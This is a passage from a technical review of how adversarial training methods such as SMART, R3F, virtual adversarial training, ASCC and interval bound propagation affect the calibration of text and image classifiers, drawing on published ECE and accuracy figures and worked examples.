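SMART's second part limits how far the model's predictions move from one update to the next. Jiang and colleagues call it Bregman proximal point optimization. If F(θ) is the objective given above, each update approximately solves

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X_i;\theta),\;p(\cdot\mid X_i;\tilde\theta_t)\bigr),\qquad \tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

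The added term compares predictions for the same unperturbed text under the current parameters, θ, and a running average of earlier ones, θ̃. Jiang and colleagues set μ to 1 and take one gradient step per update. They set β to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and to 0.999 afterwards, so the average covers roughly the last 100 updates at first and the last 1,000 later.

At the start of fine-tuning, the new classification layer gives all classes similar probabilities. The proximal term slows the rise in confidence from there, because the running average lags behind the current model. It doesn't limit how confident the model can eventually become, because if training goes on long enough, the average catches up and the term falls to zero at whatever confidence the model has reached.

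Whether the average catches up depends on dataset size. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so six passes in batches of 32 take about 470 updates. By the formula above, the starting parameters still make up about 41% of the average at the end. On MNLI, an inference dataset with 393,000 training examples, their share is practically zero. If the proximal term lowers final confidence at all, it should do so mainly on small datasets. This is an inference from the settings, since Jiang and colleagues tested the two parts of SMART only for accuracy.

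On RTE, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 70.8% without the smoothness penalty and 71.2% without the proximal term, so either part alone produced all or nearly all of the gain. Overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so its maximum fell from 36.5 to 28.8 points. On the much larger SST-2, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.0%, so any clear improvement in calibration there would have to come from changes in the confidence values.

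### Random noise instead of a search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the adversarial search. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's symmetrized divergence but perturbs the embeddings with random noise z, from either a normal or a uniform distribution:

$$-\log p(y\mid X;\theta)+\lambda\,D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X;\theta),\;p(\cdot\mid X+z;\theta)\bigr)$$

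Each update takes one forward and one backward pass in ordinary fine-tuning, two forward passes and one backward pass in R3F, and two of each in SMART with a single search step. Aghajanyan and colleagues estimate that R3F takes about a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and that SMART takes twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

For two classes and small perturbations, the average penalty from random noise is 1/N of the penalty from the worst perturbation of the same length, where N is the number of entries in the embeddings (76,800 in the example above). The penalty is smaller because random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Both penalties contain the same factor p(1 − p), so R3F should affect confidence in the same way as SMART with a much smaller λ. Its penalty also vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

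R3F was about as accurate as SMART despite its weaker perturbation. With RoBERTa-large, its best of ten runs scored 71.2 on CoLA and 97.0 on SST-2, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 70.6 and 96.9 for SMART. On IMDB film reviews, however, Miyato and colleagues had found that every adversarial variant beat every variant with random noise. They used a recurrent network from before BERT, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Neither comparison measured calibration.

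### Virtual adversarial training on six datasets

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from Kong and colleagues, who compared their own method with virtual adversarial training and others. They fine-tuned BERT-base on posts from 20 Newsgroups, scientific articles from Web of Science and questions from Yahoo! Answers. They used each collection once with all its categories and once with some left out, which gave six datasets. They averaged every result over five random seeds.

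They tried three perturbation sizes for virtual adversarial training (VAT), 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the development set. This favours good calibration, whereas someone trying to improve a classifier would normally choose the size by accuracy. The last column shows ordinary BERT after temperature scaling, which doesn't change its accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages on clean test text.

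| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, VAT | ECE, BERT | ECE, VAT | ECE, BERT with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 15 groups | 87.42 | 87.61 | 9.24 | 9.07 | 4.42 |
| 20 Newsgroups, all 20 | 84.55 | 85.20 | 11.61 | 11.28 | 8.17 |
| Web of Science, 100 categories | 81.94 | 81.65 | 6.81 | 7.27 | 3.63 |
| Web of Science, all 134 | 79.40 | 79.71 | 6.74 | 6.76 | 4.43 |
| Yahoo, 8 categories | 73.58 | 73.71 | 10.11 | 10.96 | 5.18 |
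| Yahoo, all 10 | 71.89 | 72.08 | 10.54 | 7.92 | 4.24 |

Virtual adversarial training lowered the ECE on three datasets and raised it on the other three. The only change larger than one point was a 2.6-point drop on the full Yahoo dataset. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on all six datasets, by between 2.3 and 6.3 points. The average ECE across the datasets was 9.2 for BERT, 8.9 for virtual adversarial training and 5.0 for temperature scaling. Without the full Yahoo dataset, the average was slightly worse for virtual adversarial training (9.1) than for BERT (8.9).

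The Yahoo result is hard to interpret. ECE rose by 0.85 on the version with eight categories, even though that version shares most of its questions with the full one and Kong and colleagues trained on both with the same learning rate and batch size. The two test sets have 48,000 and 60,000 questions, so chance in the choice of test questions can hardly explain the difference. Variation between training runs might, but Kong and colleagues published averages without a spread and ran significance tests only for their own method against the others.

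Changes in confidence can also be estimated from accuracy and ECE, because a model that is overconfident in every bin has a mean confidence equal to its accuracy plus its ECE. On the assumption that the models were overconfident in every bin, virtual adversarial training raised mean confidence on five of the six datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.0 points, and lowered it only on the full Yahoo dataset, from 82.4% to 80.0%. On the full 20 Newsgroups dataset, accuracy rose by 0.65 points and ECE fell by 0.33, so mean confidence would have risen by 0.32, and ECE would have fallen only because accuracy rose more. Kong and colleagues describe BERT as overconfident, but the estimate requires overconfidence in every bin.

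Two other methods in the same comparison penalize certainty. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target probability, here 5% or 10%, to the other classes, and an entropy penalty acts directly on confident outputs. Their average ECEs were 4.7 and 4.5, about half that of BERT. The penalty in virtual adversarial training does not discourage certainty, which probably explains most of the difference in calibration.

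Virtual adversarial training helped somewhat in detecting texts from an unfamiliar source. Kong and colleagues mixed such texts into the test set, flagged every text on which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, and averaged the F1 score over thresholds up to 50%. When the newsgroup classifier was given film reviews, virtual adversarial training raised the score from BERT's 21.7 to 29.6. The score rose from 49.8 to 54.6 for news given to the science classifier, and from 13.9 to 17.7 for Yelp reviews given to the Yahoo classifier. For unseen categories from the same source, it rose or fell by less than one point. Temperature scaling beat virtual adversarial training on five of the six tests.

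An earlier result on IMDB is more favourable. Miyato and colleagues tracked the average loss on test reviews during training. The loss began to rise again late in ordinary and adversarial training, as happens when a model grows more confident in its mistakes. It stayed low with virtual adversarial training, which had an error rate of 5.91%, compared with 7.39% for the baseline. But this model also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which virtual adversarial training can use because it needs no labels. The additional text may therefore explain the result as much as the penalty does. A low test loss can also reflect better accuracy as well as better calibration.

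### From virtual adversarial training to SMART

Kong and colleagues' figures are a fairly good guide to the effect of SMART's smoothness penalty. They took their range of perturbation sizes from Jiang and colleagues, and for small perturbations the symmetrized divergence is about twice the one-way version, so using it amounts to doubling λ. The figures don't cover the proximal update, which virtual adversarial training lacks. On datasets of this size, however, the running average would retain little of the starting parameters by the end of training. Their share falls to about 1.5% after ten passes over the smallest dataset. SMART's ECE on these datasets would probably be close to that of virtual adversarial training, but the two could differ on a dataset as small as RTE.

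Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, measured the calibration of SMART itself. They compared ordinary BERT-base, SMART and their own method, SALT, on clean SST-2 sentences, using ten confidence bins. They found BERT and SMART more prone to overconfident predictions than SALT, and credited only SALT with lowering the ECE. All six people who wrote *SMART* also co-wrote this paper, so they are unlikely to have run SMART badly. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, on which SMART barely improves accuracy.

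SALT uses the same smoothness penalty as SMART, but its gradient accounts for how the worst perturbation changes when the parameters change. Zuo and colleagues argue that without this correction the perturbations can become too strong, so that the model underfits clean text. SMART did have a higher loss than SALT on both the training and validation sentences of SST-2. In German–English translation, SMART's quality dropped steadily as the perturbation limit rose from 0.01 to 0.5. A heavy penalty can evidently limit a model's performance, but on SST-2 the slightly worse fit did not make SMART underconfident.

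Jiang and colleagues' error analysis offers some evidence in SMART's favour. Each of the MNLI examples they analysed has labels from five annotators, who often disagree. They measured the cross-entropy between RoBERTa's predictions and the annotators' votes, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split among the annotators. SMART improved the match at every level of agreement, and most where the annotators disagreed most. A model scores badly if it puts nearly all its probability on one label when the annotators split three to two, so the result suggests that SMART gives more suitable probabilities for ambiguous text. But SMART was also more accurate on these examples, which must account for some of the improvement.

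No one appears to have measured SMART's calibration on attacked text. The closest evidence is accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to mislead a model. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on ANLI from 51.9% to 56.9%. The model's average confidence could therefore exceed its accuracy by at most 43.1 points, down from 48.1, which still allows for substantial overconfidence.

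### Related claims about smoothness

The idea that smoother models are better calibrated has other support. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that models tend to be poorly calibrated on inputs where a small perturbation easily changes the prediction. But their remedy was to soften the training labels of those inputs, which penalizes certainty, as label smoothing does. Its success is therefore not evidence that a smoothness penalty improves calibration.

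*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) introduces JACHESS, which penalizes the first and second derivatives of a language model's intermediate layers with respect to their inputs. These derivatives are taken before the softmax, so they lack the factor p(1 − p) that weakens SMART's penalty when the model is confident. Any improvement in calibration from JACHESS therefore may not carry over to SMART.

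*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) claims that smooth representations improve calibration because confidence then changes gradually as the input varies. But confidence can change gradually and still be too high everywhere, as SMART's result on SST-2 illustrates.

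## Training on substituted words

Word-substitution training, unlike FreeLB and SMART, works with real texts or with regions of embedding space around them. A developer can add an attack's outputs to the training set once, repeat the attack during training, search the region between the embeddings of synonyms, or minimize a bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions. These procedures can change confidence in different directions because they differ in how easily the model can fit the altered inputs and in the targets they assign to those inputs.

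### Adding attack outputs once

The simplest procedure, and the most common according to Raina and colleagues, is to attack an ordinarily trained model and add the resulting texts to the training set, each with the label of its original text. A new model then trains on the enlarged set with the ordinary loss.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), the TextFooler attack produced 7,382 adversarial texts from 9,595 training reviews, which made up 43% of the training set once they were added. A stricter version of the attack produced only 825, or 8%. Adding the TextFooler texts lowered BERT's accuracy on clean test reviews, while adding the stricter attack's texts raised it slightly. Neither addition made the model much harder to attack.

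Each altered text has a one-hot label, which sets the target probability at 100% for one class and 0% for the others. Training therefore rewards certainty on altered text, as FreeLB does on perturbed embeddings. The added texts also stay the same throughout training, and they are built to fool the earlier model, not the new one. An encoder can probably fit them as closely as it fits clean text, so there is little reason to expect them to lower its confidence on clean text.

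The gain in accuracy may be largely specific to the attack used to generate the training texts. Raina and colleagues tried the procedure with DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points under three word-substitution attacks. Its accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89.0% to 87.1%, which raised the highest possible overconfidence on those reviews from 11.0 to 12.9 points.

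### Renewing the substitutions during training

Yoo and Qi's A2T (2021) regenerates the altered texts during training so that they target the current model. Once the model has fitted one set of substitutions, the next search can find others, so the robust training loss should fall more slowly. If the search keeps finding texts that the model gets wrong, high confidence in those wrong answers increases the loss, and the model may become less confident in general. If the model learns to classify all the altered texts correctly, the one-hot labels again push its confidence towards 100%.

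The search has to be selective because the median IMDB review has 10³¹ allowed versions under the substitution rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses no search and draws random substitutions for every training batch. It replaces each word with one of up to 100 near neighbours, all equally likely, and trains on the altered texts instead of the originals. Exact copies of the clean texts therefore hardly ever appear in training.

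SAFER classifies a text by a vote over many randomly altered versions of it. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, the vote was right on 88.5% of clean reviews when each word had up to 20 possible substitutes, and on 67.5% when it had up to 1,000. Substitutions can thus become so loose that the original text is hard to recognize. Average confidence on clean text could exceed accuracy by at most 11.5 points with the smaller limit and 32.5 points with the larger one.

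### The convex hull of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, return to embeddings but use synonyms to define the permitted region. Their method, ASCC, replaces the vector of each word with a weighted average of the vectors of its allowed substitutes, which include the word itself:

$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

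The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. Dong and colleagues take gradient steps on the weights *a* to search for the average that most changes the prediction. A mixture of several words is not a text, so they add a penalty that favours putting most of the weight on one word. In one of their comparisons, this penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

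The model then trains on the loss

$$-\log p(y\mid v(x))+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid v(x))\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat v(x))\bigr).$$

Only the clean text is trained against a one-hot label here. The target for the altered text is the model's own prediction on the clean text, as in virtual adversarial training. The KL penalty, like SMART's, becomes small when the model is nearly certain.

Training with ASCC can also reduce the penalty by moving the vectors of synonyms closer together, since its gradient reaches all of them. If the vectors coincide, the penalty is zero at any confidence, and the ordinary loss can raise confidence as usual. Dong and colleagues initialized an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network, with word vectors from a model trained with ASCC. Its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended LSTM, so much of the effect seems to come from the vectors.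 This would fit the finding by Raina and colleagues that mean confidence on clean reviews was slightly higher with ASCC than with ordinary training.

### Bounding the loss over all substitutions

Jia and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the loss that any combination of allowed substitutions could cause. For each word, they draw the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all its substitutes. Interval bound propagation then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take for inputs in these boxes. The last layer gives an upper bound u on the loss, and training minimizes

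$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y)+\kappa\,u(x,y),$$

where L is the ordinary loss on the clean text. Jia and colleagues start with small boxes and a small κ and increase both during training.

A bound can be much higher than the worst loss that any real substitution causes. Suppose a text consists of one word with the vector (0.5, 0.5), and the word has two synonyms with vectors (1.1, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). Suppose also that a linear classifier's logit for the correct class exceeds its logit for the other class by w(x₁ + x₂), where w is positive. The difference is w for the original word and 0.8w and w for the synonyms, so the classifier is right on all three. The difference is at least 0.8w everywhere in the convex hull of the three vectors. But the box around them has a corner at (0.1, −0.3), where no word lies, and the difference there is −0.2w.

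Larger logits now increase the bound. With κ = 0.5, the total loss is

$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+e^{-w}\bigr)+\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+e^{0.2w}\bigr),$$

which is lowest at w ≈ 2, where the confidence is 88% on the original word and 83% on the worst synonym. With κ = 0.8, the confidence on the original word is only 59%. The classifier makes no mistakes on any of the three words, so it is underconfident, and the looseness of the bound is the only cause.

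A tighter bound has the opposite effect. If the difference at the corner were +0.2w, both parts of the loss would fall as w grew. Reducing the bound to 0.018 would require w = 20, which would make confidence on the original word nearly 100%.

Jia and colleagues report that training to minimize the bound also makes it much tighter. They pass the word vectors through a learned layer before drawing the boxes, so training can arrange synonyms in a way that the boxes fit closely.

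Ye and colleagues compared methods by certified accuracy, the share of test texts on which a method can prove that no allowed substitution leads to a wrong prediction. Jia and colleagues' method reached 79.7% on IMDB but 14.0% on Amazon reviews. On a certified text, the correct class stays ahead even in the worst case of the bound, so larger logits lower the bound. If training texts behave like test texts, training on the bound would raise confidence on most IMDB reviews and hold it down on many Amazon reviews. However, some uncertified texts are misclassified even without substitutions, and certified accuracy does not measure the predicted probabilities. The idea that a loose bound makes trained networks underconfident remains a hypothesis until someone compares their mean confidence with their accuracy.

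### When a substitution changes the correct label

All these procedures assume that a substitution doesn't change the correct label, which is often roughly true. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), people classified original and adversarial texts about equally well, but some substitutions changed the meaning, such as "isis shooting" to "isis filming". *EDA* (2019) points out that long sentences can take more changes and still keep their class, so substitutions probably change the correct label more often in short texts.

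Label changes distort calibration measurements on substituted text. Suppose that a two-class model has 95% mean confidence and 95% accuracy on such text, scored with the original labels. Its confidence gap appears to be zero. Now suppose that 10% of the substitutions really changed the label, independently of the model's errors. The model is then right on 90% of the texts it seemed to get right and on 10% of those it seemed to get wrong:

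$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86$$

True accuracy is 86%, and the model is overconfident by 9 points.

In general, if a is the accuracy with the original labels and η is the share of changed labels, true accuracy is a − η(2a − 1). True accuracy is therefore lower than a when a is above 50% and higher when a is below 50%. If a strong attack lowers apparent accuracy to 20% and η = 10%, true accuracy is 26%, so using the original labels overstates the model's overconfidence by 6 points.

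Independence is doubtful for attacked text, because attacks select substitutions that change the prediction, and a prediction may change because the meaning did. In the example with 95% accuracy, true accuracy would be 95% if the texts whose labels changed included all the model's apparent errors, and 85% if they included none. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, and measuring it requires new human labels for the altered texts.

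Wrong labels in training can make a model underconfident or overconfident. If the substitutions had changed the correct label of 10% of the TextFooler texts described above, 4.3% of the enlarged training set would be mislabelled. A model that could not tell the mislabelled texts from the others would minimize its loss at a confidence of about 96%, even if it could classify clean text perfectly. Khan and Misri produced this kind of underconfidence with wrong labels. But an encoder may memorize the mislabelled texts, or learn to ignore the word that changed the meaning, and then be confidently wrong on a natural text in which that word matters.

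### Calibration after random synonym replacement

The most direct measurements come from training on random substitutions rather than ones chosen by an attack. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and BERT-base on questions (TREC), film-review sentences (SST-2) and newsgroup posts, using both the full training set and 10% of it. For synonym replacement, they replaced between 5% and 15% of the words in a text with random synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and chose the percentage by classification performance. The table gives the ECE on clean test text, in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training with synonym replacement, averaged over five seeds.

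| Encoder and training data | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full | 2.41 → 2.19 | 4.13 → 3.48 | 9.51 → 9.31 |
| RoBERTa, 10% | 4.08 → 3.37 | 7.42 → 7.22 | 11.37 → 10.54 |
| BERT, full | 2.44 → 1.96 | 5.19 → 5.11 | 9.98 → 9.60 |
| BERT, 10% | 4.43 → 4.67 | 9.49 → 8.62 | 10.90 → 10.93 |

Synonym replacement lowered the ECE in ten of the twelve comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point. The average fell from 6.8% to 6.4%. Kim and colleagues did not report how much the results varied across random seeds, so any single difference could be due to chance, though the direction is fairly consistent.

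Accuracy hardly changed on average, so the improvement must come from the confidence values. If the models were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence must have fallen by about 0.4 points. The average test loss fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. For RoBERTa on the full SST-2 data, it fell from 0.264 to 0.208 at almost the same accuracy, which is consistent with the model becoming less confident in its wrong predictions.

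The same study also tested EDA, which combines synonym replacement with random insertion, swapping and deletion of words. EDA lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons, to an average of 5.8%. Randomly inserting punctuation marks, which leaves every word in place, gave an average of 6.9%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the squared error of the probabilities (the Brier score) had a larger effect than either, lowering the average to 4.9%.

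Kim and colleagues suggest that alterations improve calibration when they make the training texts more varied and bring them closer to unseen text. In RoBERTa's last layer, EDA's texts were indeed further from their originals than those from synonym replacement. On 20 Newsgroups, texts with added punctuation were also further from their originals than texts with synonyms, and closer to the test texts, but training on them gave a worse ECE with both encoders. A simpler explanation may be that random synonyms make training texts harder to memorize, so the model takes longer to reach the stage where it can lower the loss only by becoming more confident.

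Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*, found a similar pattern on a different task, marking the names of people, places and other entities in a sentence. They fine-tuned a multilingual DeBERTa with ten seeds on each of six genres. Synonym replacement lowered the ECE in five genres, by less than one percentage point in four of them and from 31.2% to 27.3% on telephone conversations. On web text, it raised the ECE from 28.9% to 29.7%. None of the reductions was significant against the existing calibration methods in the study. The ECEs are high partly because the model's confidence in an entity is the product of its token probabilities, so their levels are not comparable with those of text classifiers.

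The share of words replaced may affect calibration. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the replacement probability separately for each genre. Calibration improved most at the lowest value, 0.1 for telephone conversations, and worsened only at the highest, 0.8 for web text. This is weak evidence, because the genres also differ in many other ways. When the test text came from a different genre than the training text, data augmentation in general helped little and sometimes made calibration worse.

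Both studies tested their models on natural text, and neither selected substitutions to raise the loss. The small improvements they found with mild, random alterations may therefore not carry over to training on an attack's outputs or to testing on attacked text.

### Accuracy in the defence benchmarks

Comparisons of defences against word substitution cover stronger training methods but do not measure calibration. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses four metrics: accuracy on clean text, accuracy under attack, the attack's success rate, and the number of queries the attack sends to the model. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) adds the relative drop in accuracy. Wang and Lin credit their own method's success to better calibrated confidence but did not measure it, and none of the seven existing defences they compare trains on substituted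 words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) does report ECE, which fell from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News and rose from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB with its defence. That defence adds randomness when the model is in use and does not change its training.

Accuracy sets limits on the confidence gap. The upper limit is the error rate, and the lower limit is 1/K minus the accuracy, because confidence with K classes is at least 1/K. The table gives these limits for Li and colleagues' results for BERT on AG News (four classes) under TextFooler, and for Jia and colleagues' results on IMDB (two classes) under a search for harmful substitutions.

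| Dataset and training | Accuracy under attack | Possible confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 19.1% | +5.9 to +80.9 |
| AG News, attack outputs added | 38.6% | −13.6 to +61.4 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 8% | +42 to +92 |
| IMDB, data augmentation | 35% | +15 to +65 |
| IMDB, interval bounds | 75% | −25 to +25 |

On attacked text, the ordinary models and the IMDB model with data augmentation must be overconfident, whatever probabilities they give. Accuracy alone does not show whether the AG News model trained on attack outputs and the IMDB model trained with interval bounds are overconfident or underconfident. On IMDB, the gap between confidence and accuracy must be smaller with interval bounds than with ordinary training, because the ranges of possible gaps do not overlap. The range for ordinary training does overlap with the ranges for added attack outputs on AG News and data augmentation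 on IMDB, so either defence could leave a larger gap than ordinary training if it raised confidence by more than accuracy.

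## Reports that adversarially trained models are underconfident

Adversarial training can make a model underconfident on clean inputs even when it works as intended. The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple example with one input variable and two overlapping classes.

### An example with an exact solution

Suppose the classes y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common and each input is a single number x. Inputs from class +1 have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Inputs from class −1 have the same spread around −μ. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class +1 are then the ratio of the two densities, and the calibrated logit (here, the difference between the logits of the two classes) is the logarithm of those odds:

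$$\log\frac{p(+1\mid x)}{p(-1\mid x)}=\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}$$

Now let an attacker shift x by up to ε, where ε is less than μ. A linear model with logit wx and positive w has the loss log(1 + e^(−wyx)), which rises as yx falls. The most harmful shift therefore moves every input by ε towards the other class. The attacked inputs still have normal distributions with standard deviation σ, but their means are now μ − ε and −(μ − ε). Adversarial training on the original classes is thus the same as ordinary training on two classes that lie closer together. The average cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, so the best logit is

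$$\frac{2(\mu-\varepsilon)x}{\sigma^2}.$$

A nonlinear model could not do better, because its worst-case loss is at least its loss under this shift, and no model has a lower loss under this shift than the calibrated model.

With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary model has the logit 2x and the adversarially trained model has the logit x. Both predict the class from the sign of x, so they have the same accuracy.

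| Model and inputs | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 69.1% | 79.6% | +10.5 |
| Adversarially trained, clean | 84.1% | 73.5% | −10.6 |
| Adversarially trained, attacked | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0 |

The adversarially trained model is calibrated on the worst-case inputs and therefore underconfident on clean ones. At x = 1, for example, it assigns 73.1% confidence to a prediction that is right 88.1% of the time. Its confidence is too low at every value of x except zero, so its ECE on clean inputs equals the average gap between accuracy and confidence, 10.6%.

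Temperature scaling with T = (μ − ε)/μ, here 0.5, would correct this underconfidence exactly. But it would also turn the model into the ordinary one, which is overconfident under attack, so no single temperature calibrates the model on both clean and attacked inputs.

The example assumes that the classes overlap. If μ is 3 instead of 1, the classes hardly overlap, accuracy is 99.87%, and the gap on clean inputs shrinks to about −0.05 points.

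It also assumes that the model cannot memorize its training data. Suppose that each input has 1,000 more coordinates of pure noise, each with standard deviation 1, and that the attacker can move the input a distance of up to 0.5. Two training inputs typically lie about 45 apart, so the regions that the attacker can reach around them don't overlap. A flexible network could predict each training input's label throughout its region with nearly 100% confidence. Its robust training loss would then be close to zero, even though the classes overlap as much as before on the one informative coordinate. At least 15.9% of its predictions on new inputs would be wrong. If it were equally confident on those inputs, it would be overconfident by about 15.9 percentage points or more.

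### Less overconfident image classifiers

The claim that adversarial training lowers confidence comes mostly from image recognition. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison. It compares 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. Most of the networks classify images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

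The ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. The robust networks had lower average confidence, even on clean images, and were consistently less confident in their mistakes. Some of the robust networks also used additional training data that their counterparts lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean confidence of wrong predictions, which differs from the confidence gap. If *a* is the accuracy, *o* the mean confidence of wrong predictions and *u* the average amount by which the confidence of right predictions falls short of 100%, then

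$$\text{confidence gap}=(1-a)\,o-a\,u.$$

A fall in *o* therefore does not determine the sign of the gap, as three invented models illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy | *o* | *u* | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 85% | 1% | +3.30 |
| Adversarially trained, A | 85% | 60% | 5% | +4.75 |
| Adversarially trained, B | 85% | 60% | 15% | −3.75 |

Models A and B are both much less confident in their mistakes than the ordinary model. But A is more overconfident overall than the ordinary model, because it makes three times as many mistakes. Only B is underconfident. Accuracy losses this large are realistic for image classifiers. One residual network in the collection classifies 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training.

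The study thus mainly supports the claim that adversarially trained models are less overconfident, which is different from being underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues write that these models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. They call only four CIFAR-10 models underconfident, meaning they have low confidence in their correct predictions. The four models use two unusual architectures, one that normalizes its features and final weights and one that combines three pretrained networks. Each architecture appears once with adversarial training and once without it, so adversarial training is probably not the cause.

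The study also reports a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 figure cannot be an ECE in the usual sense, since most of the ordinary networks are about 95% accurate and very confident. The apparent improvement therefore cannot be used as evidence about calibration.

### Small perturbations and corrupted images

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, report ECEs that fit the usual definition. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations than is usual for images. They limited either the change in each colour value to 1/255 of its range, compared with the usual 8/255, or the length of the whole perturbation to 0.1. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images with 15 kinds of damage,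 such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

The table's last column is the accuracy plus the ECE before temperature scaling. This sum equals a network's mean confidence if the network is overconfident in every bin.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Mean confidence if overconfident throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% | 91.2% |
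| Adversarial, 1/255 per value | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 83.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% | 93.9% |

Adversarial training clearly improved calibration on corrupted images, but probably not by lowering confidence. With the first kind of perturbation, accuracy rose by 8.1 points and ECE fell by only 5.8 points. If both networks were overconfident throughout, mean confidence must have risen by 2.3 points. Kireev and colleagues did not publish signed gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is uncertain whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence, but these figures are not evidence of underconfidence.

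The results after temperature scaling support this reading. Each network received a temperature that minimized its ECE on clean images, which corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence on those images. If adversarial training had only lowered confidence uniformly, scaling should have removed most of its advantage, but 4.6 of the 5.8 points remained.

At the larger, usual perturbation limit of 8/255, however, accuracy on damaged images fell to 73.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's. The ECE tended to fall as the limit increased, which Kireev and colleagues expected because a classifier that gives all classes equal probability is perfectly calibrated on balanced data. Lower confidence probably explains the lower ECE here, but a model can lose a lot of confidence before it becomes underconfident on images it often gets wrong.

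On corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes, whether adversarial training raised or lowered the ECE depended on the kind of perturbation. The ECE was 10.0% after ordinary training, 12.4% after adversarial training with a limit on the change to each colour value, and 9.4% with a limit on the perturbation's total length. Accuracy was between 47.5% and 48.4% in all three cases.

### Attacks that lower confidence in the right answer

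An image classifier can also be underconfident on particular inputs while it is overconfident on average. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, search for such inputs deliberately. An ordinary attack tries to change the predicted class, whereas theirs keeps the correct class on top and lowers its probability. The attack minimizes

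$$-\log p_y-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k,$$

where the first term favours the correct class y and the second favours equal probabilities for all K classes. With ten classes and λ = 5, the minimum gives the correct class a probability of 25% and each of the others about 8.3%. The prediction is still right, but with very little confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the attack produced images on which an ordinarily trained network's confidence was 69 points below its accuracy. The same images had almost no such effect on networks with other architectures. A network trained with PGD partly resisted the attack because, according to Cheng and colleagues, PGD training raises the lowest confidence found in the neighbourhood of an image.

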